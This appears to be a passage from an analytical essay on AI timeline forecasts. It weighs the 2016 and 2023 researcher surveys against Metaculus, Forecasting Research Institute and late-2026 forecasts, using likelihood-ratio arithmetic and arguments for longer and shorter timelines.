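The genome project and fusion research show how much a forecast depends on the distance left to the goal. Geneticists knew that the human genome had about three billion letters and could count how many they had read, and their predicted completion date was nearly right. Fusion physicists could also calculate their target, which was the temperature, density and confinement that a power plant would need. For roughly three decades they approached it about as fast as chips were improving. Then progress came to depend on one very large international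 reactor, ITER. Its partners planned in 2006 to switch it on in 2016, and in 2024 its managers moved the start of research to 2034. The AI researchers who answered the 2016 survey also had a fast trend in computing power, but no agreed numerical target.

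## Whether the long forecasts have been shown to be wrong

AGI has no agreed numerical target, so nobody can check the 2016 forecast by measuring progress towards it. The only direct test is when HLMI arrives, and it had not arrived by December 2026. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, but no machine can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Robots still struggle in ordinary homes, as Brooks observed. People who accuse earlier researchers of bias usually assume that AGI is now close, which may be right but is also a forecast.

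### What an early arrival would show

The averaged 2016 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. A straight line between these points gives, for 2030,

10% + 40% × (2030 − 2025) / (2061 − 2025) ≈ 15.6%.

Statisticians often model waiting times with a Weibull curve. One that passes through the same two points gives about 16%, so the straight line is accurate enough here.

A rival forecaster in 2016 might have given HLMI a 50% chance by 2030. Some people did hold such views, at least for weaker definitions, as Legg's 2009 post had an expected date of 2028. If HLMI arrives by 2030, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.156, or about 3.2, in favour of the rival. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.844 / 0.5, or about 1.7, in favour of the 2016 forecast.

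A factor of 3.2 is meaningful evidence against the longer 2016 forecast, but it doesn't refute it. Someone who had favoured that forecast over its rival by 4 to 1 would still favour it slightly, by 4 to 3.2.

Nobody knows yet which way this will go, so today's evidence is weaker still. Suppose someone starts out trusting the two forecasts equally and now thinks HLMI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030. Trust in the rival would rise to 76% if HLMI arrived and fall to 37% if it did not, so for now it should be

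0.6 × 76% + 0.4 × 37% ≈ 61%.

This assumes that recent progress is evidence about the two forecasts only because it changes the likely arrival date. The same progress could count more strongly for or against a forecaster who also predicted how AI would progress.

### How the definition changes the result

The same calculation gives quite different results for other forecasts. In each row below, the rival forecast gives a 50% chance of reaching the same threshold by 2030.

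| Long forecast | Its chance by 2030 | Rival's gain if the threshold is reached by then | Long forecast's gain if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2016 survey | 15.6% | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Full automation of labour, 2016 survey | 5.7% | 8.7 | 1.9 |
| Müller and Bostrom's weaker HLMI, 2012–13 | 27.8% | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The figure for full automation is rough because it assumes that the chance rises in a straight line from 0% in 2016 to 50% in 2138. HLMI and full automation describe nearly the same event, and averaging their chances gives about 11%, for a factor of almost five.

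Under a looser definition, AGI is more likely to arrive early, but an early arrival would count less against the long forecasts because respondents gave it a higher probability. Each forecast should also be judged by the threshold it specified. An AI that could do all intellectual work in 2028 but could not repair a roof would meet many definitions of AGI, but would leave the 2016 forecast for HLMI undecided.

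Averaging the forecasts also hides how wrong individual ones may be. If nine people give HLMI a 5% chance by 2030 and a tenth is certain of it, their average is 14.5%, which looks sensible whatever happens. Among 2016 respondents who gave probabilities for full automation, the median was 0.01% within 20 years. If full automation arrived by 2036, that forecast would be refuted by any standard, since someone who had said 50% would have given the outcome 5,000 times the probability.

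### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

The largest published survey of AI researchers is three years old. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers collected in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey mentions a 2024 round with results "coming soon".

The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel of experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026. On Metaculus, anyone can predict when the first "general AI" will appear. According to Longterm Wiki, that system must pass a hard Turing test, pass tests of academic knowledge and programming, and be able to assemble a model car.

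The most recent forecasts come from people who follow AI closely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gave theirs on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Two weeks later Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal" AGI before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*.

| Who and when | What has to exist | Forecast |
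|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | For any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | Commercial AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median 2050 |
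| Metaculus, late July 2026 | A system that passes the four tests above | November 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | AI that handles the cognitive tasks most people perform | 65% before 2028 |

Between 2016 and 2023, researchers moved their 50% date for HLMI from 2061 to 2047, but their near-term forecasts hardly changed. The 2023 forecast reached 10% in 2027 and, by Adamczewski's figures, 20% in 2031. A straight line between those points gives 17.5% by 2030, only two points more than the 2016 forecast, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in between. The 2016 forecast had also reached 10% earlier, in 2025, so its weakness was not that researchers refused to consider early dates.

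The 2023 respondents estimated what fraction of the way to human level their own area had come since they joined it, and their answers implied a median wait of 19 years. Their experience of progress therefore fits their 24-year forecast for HLMI much better than their 93-year forecast for full automation.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. Given an 80% chance of that happening, the overall chance is 40% by 2050 and reaches 50% in about 2057. This is close to the 2016 date, even though the new definition leaves out physical work. In other ways that definition is harder to meet, since it requires AI to beat very good professionals and convince a majority of the panel. The experts also answered before most of the year's results in mathematics.

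Metaculus users expect AGI far sooner. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts of this kind have shortened from about 50 years to five, even where the criteria include robotics. The expected date has recently been fairly steady. For an easier question, Anthony's (2020) *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, it was 17 October 2027 in October 2025 and 3 September 2027 in July 2026. If it had followed Platt's law, the date would have moved later by about nine months.

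### The November 2026 forecasts

Much of the latest movement in forecasts stems from early November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues translate into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% in even their most aggressive model. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it.

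So people with early timelines were also surprised, and their dates have moved both ways. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates closer again, with Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone going from late 2029 to mid-2028. These revisions are reasonable responses to new data, but a forecast that moves by years within months is an unreliable standard for judging one from 2016.

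The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the most recent forecasts are slightly too early. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and reports that the podcaster Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. So many of these people were reacting to the same METR report that their agreement should count as little more than one piece of evidence.

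### The best current case for longer timelines

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings, but soon objected to what others inferred from them. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything. They think this step will depend on work outside the laboratory, such as collecting data about other kinds of jobs. The METR report contains no evidence about that. Tadepalli also suspects that some of the acceleration came from more computing power for experiments.

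HLMI needs a further step into physical work. Suppose someone accepts a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, then a 50% chance that this leads to AI that can do all intellectual work by 2030, and then a 50% chance that machines can also do all physical work by that date. The chance of HLMI by 2030 is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15%,

which is almost exactly what the 2016 forecast implied. The last two figures are guesses, and an AI that greatly sped up research would presumably speed up robotics too. But the example shows that a person can take the evidence of 2026 seriously and still end up near the old number.

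Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts Erdil with Lifland, who differs from him mainly over what rising benchmark scores mean for AGI. People with longer timelines predicted 2025 progress about as well as everyone else, so a long timeline need not come from ignoring the scores.

In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a reason to discount such scores. They argued that deep learning had succeeded mainly at tasks with easily defined goals, such as chess and Go. Elsewhere, even stating the problem can be hard. They cite a team of data scientists who struggled to decide what their car-financing program should predict. Real work also involves endless unusual cases, so turning a successful prototype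 into a working product may take five or ten years. This objection still applies under the 2016 instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", because a machine that fails in unusual cases isn't yet better than a worker.

Results from 2026 partly support the essay's argument. AI's greatest successes have been in mathematics, where a program can check every step of a proof, while household robots face the kind of variety the essay described. But chatbots now write good essays and answer common-sense questions, and neither task has a simple definition of success. The essay also dismissed talk of imminent AGI as out of touch with reality, which was much easier to defend when it was written, around 2022.

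Many researchers still doubted current methods in 2025. Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that 76% of 475 researchers surveyed that March by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about current approaches, so someone who expected a new method soon could have given this answer and still predicted an early date for AGI.

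Not every sceptic expects technology in general to move slowly. Ramez Naam, a futurist who foresaw the fall in the cost of solar power and batteries, doubts that AI will improve itself explosively. His essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) takes the sceptical side of a debate with the blog's host. It appeared in September, before the METR report.

Recent progress is stronger evidence against the sceptics than any of these arguments. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Progress was also faster than Todd himself had predicted in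 March 2025, in forecasts that critics had called hype. This is a good reason to expect the next year's progress to beat cautious forecasts, though 18 months is too short a period to show how long the steps beyond AI research will take.

### Late medians, overconfidence and bias

Critics of the old forecasts often conflate three claims that each need different evidence: that the median dates were too late, that respondents were too confident, and that their reasoning was biased.

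A median around 2060 now looks too late for AI that only has to do intellectual work. It would be about right only if the forecasts of November 2026 were much too early, and recent forecasts have mostly erred by being too late. The case is weaker for HLMI as the 2016 survey defined it, because much depends on robots. Even if that median proves too late, the whole forecast would not necessarily be bad, since the averaged curve gave HLMI roughly a one in six chance of arriving by 2030.

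The charge of overconfidence fits individuals better than the group. Adamczewski combined the two questions in the 2023 survey and found that a quarter of respondents gave automation of all tasks or occupations less than a 1% chance by 2048, while another quarter gave it more than 60%. The people in the lowest quarter would need very strong reasons to be that sure, given how many of their colleagues disagreed. If automation arrives by then, a forecaster who said 50% will have given the actual outcome more than 50 times the probability that any of them did, whereas if it doesn't, they will have given the outcome only about twice the probability that forecaster did.

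Some overconfidence is visible before any outcome is known. In 2016, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation. These can't both be right, and 0.01% is harder to defend.

The date HLMI arrives is weak evidence of whether forecasters were biased, because bias concerns how they reached their dates. Mowshowitz notes that timelines will lengthen if laboratories or governments deliberately slow development. HLMI might then arrive in 2061 for a reason unrelated to the respondents' reasoning. The survey asked people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", and it is unclear whether a deliberate pause would count as such a disruption.

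The reactions to METR's report show how hard it is to identify bias even when the evidence is recent. Mowshowitz thinks that many of the people who changed their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal progress. He also worries that some people are now overreacting. Tadepalli thinks people are updating too quickly. They had read the same report but disagree about how strong it is as evidence about what comes after automated AI research.
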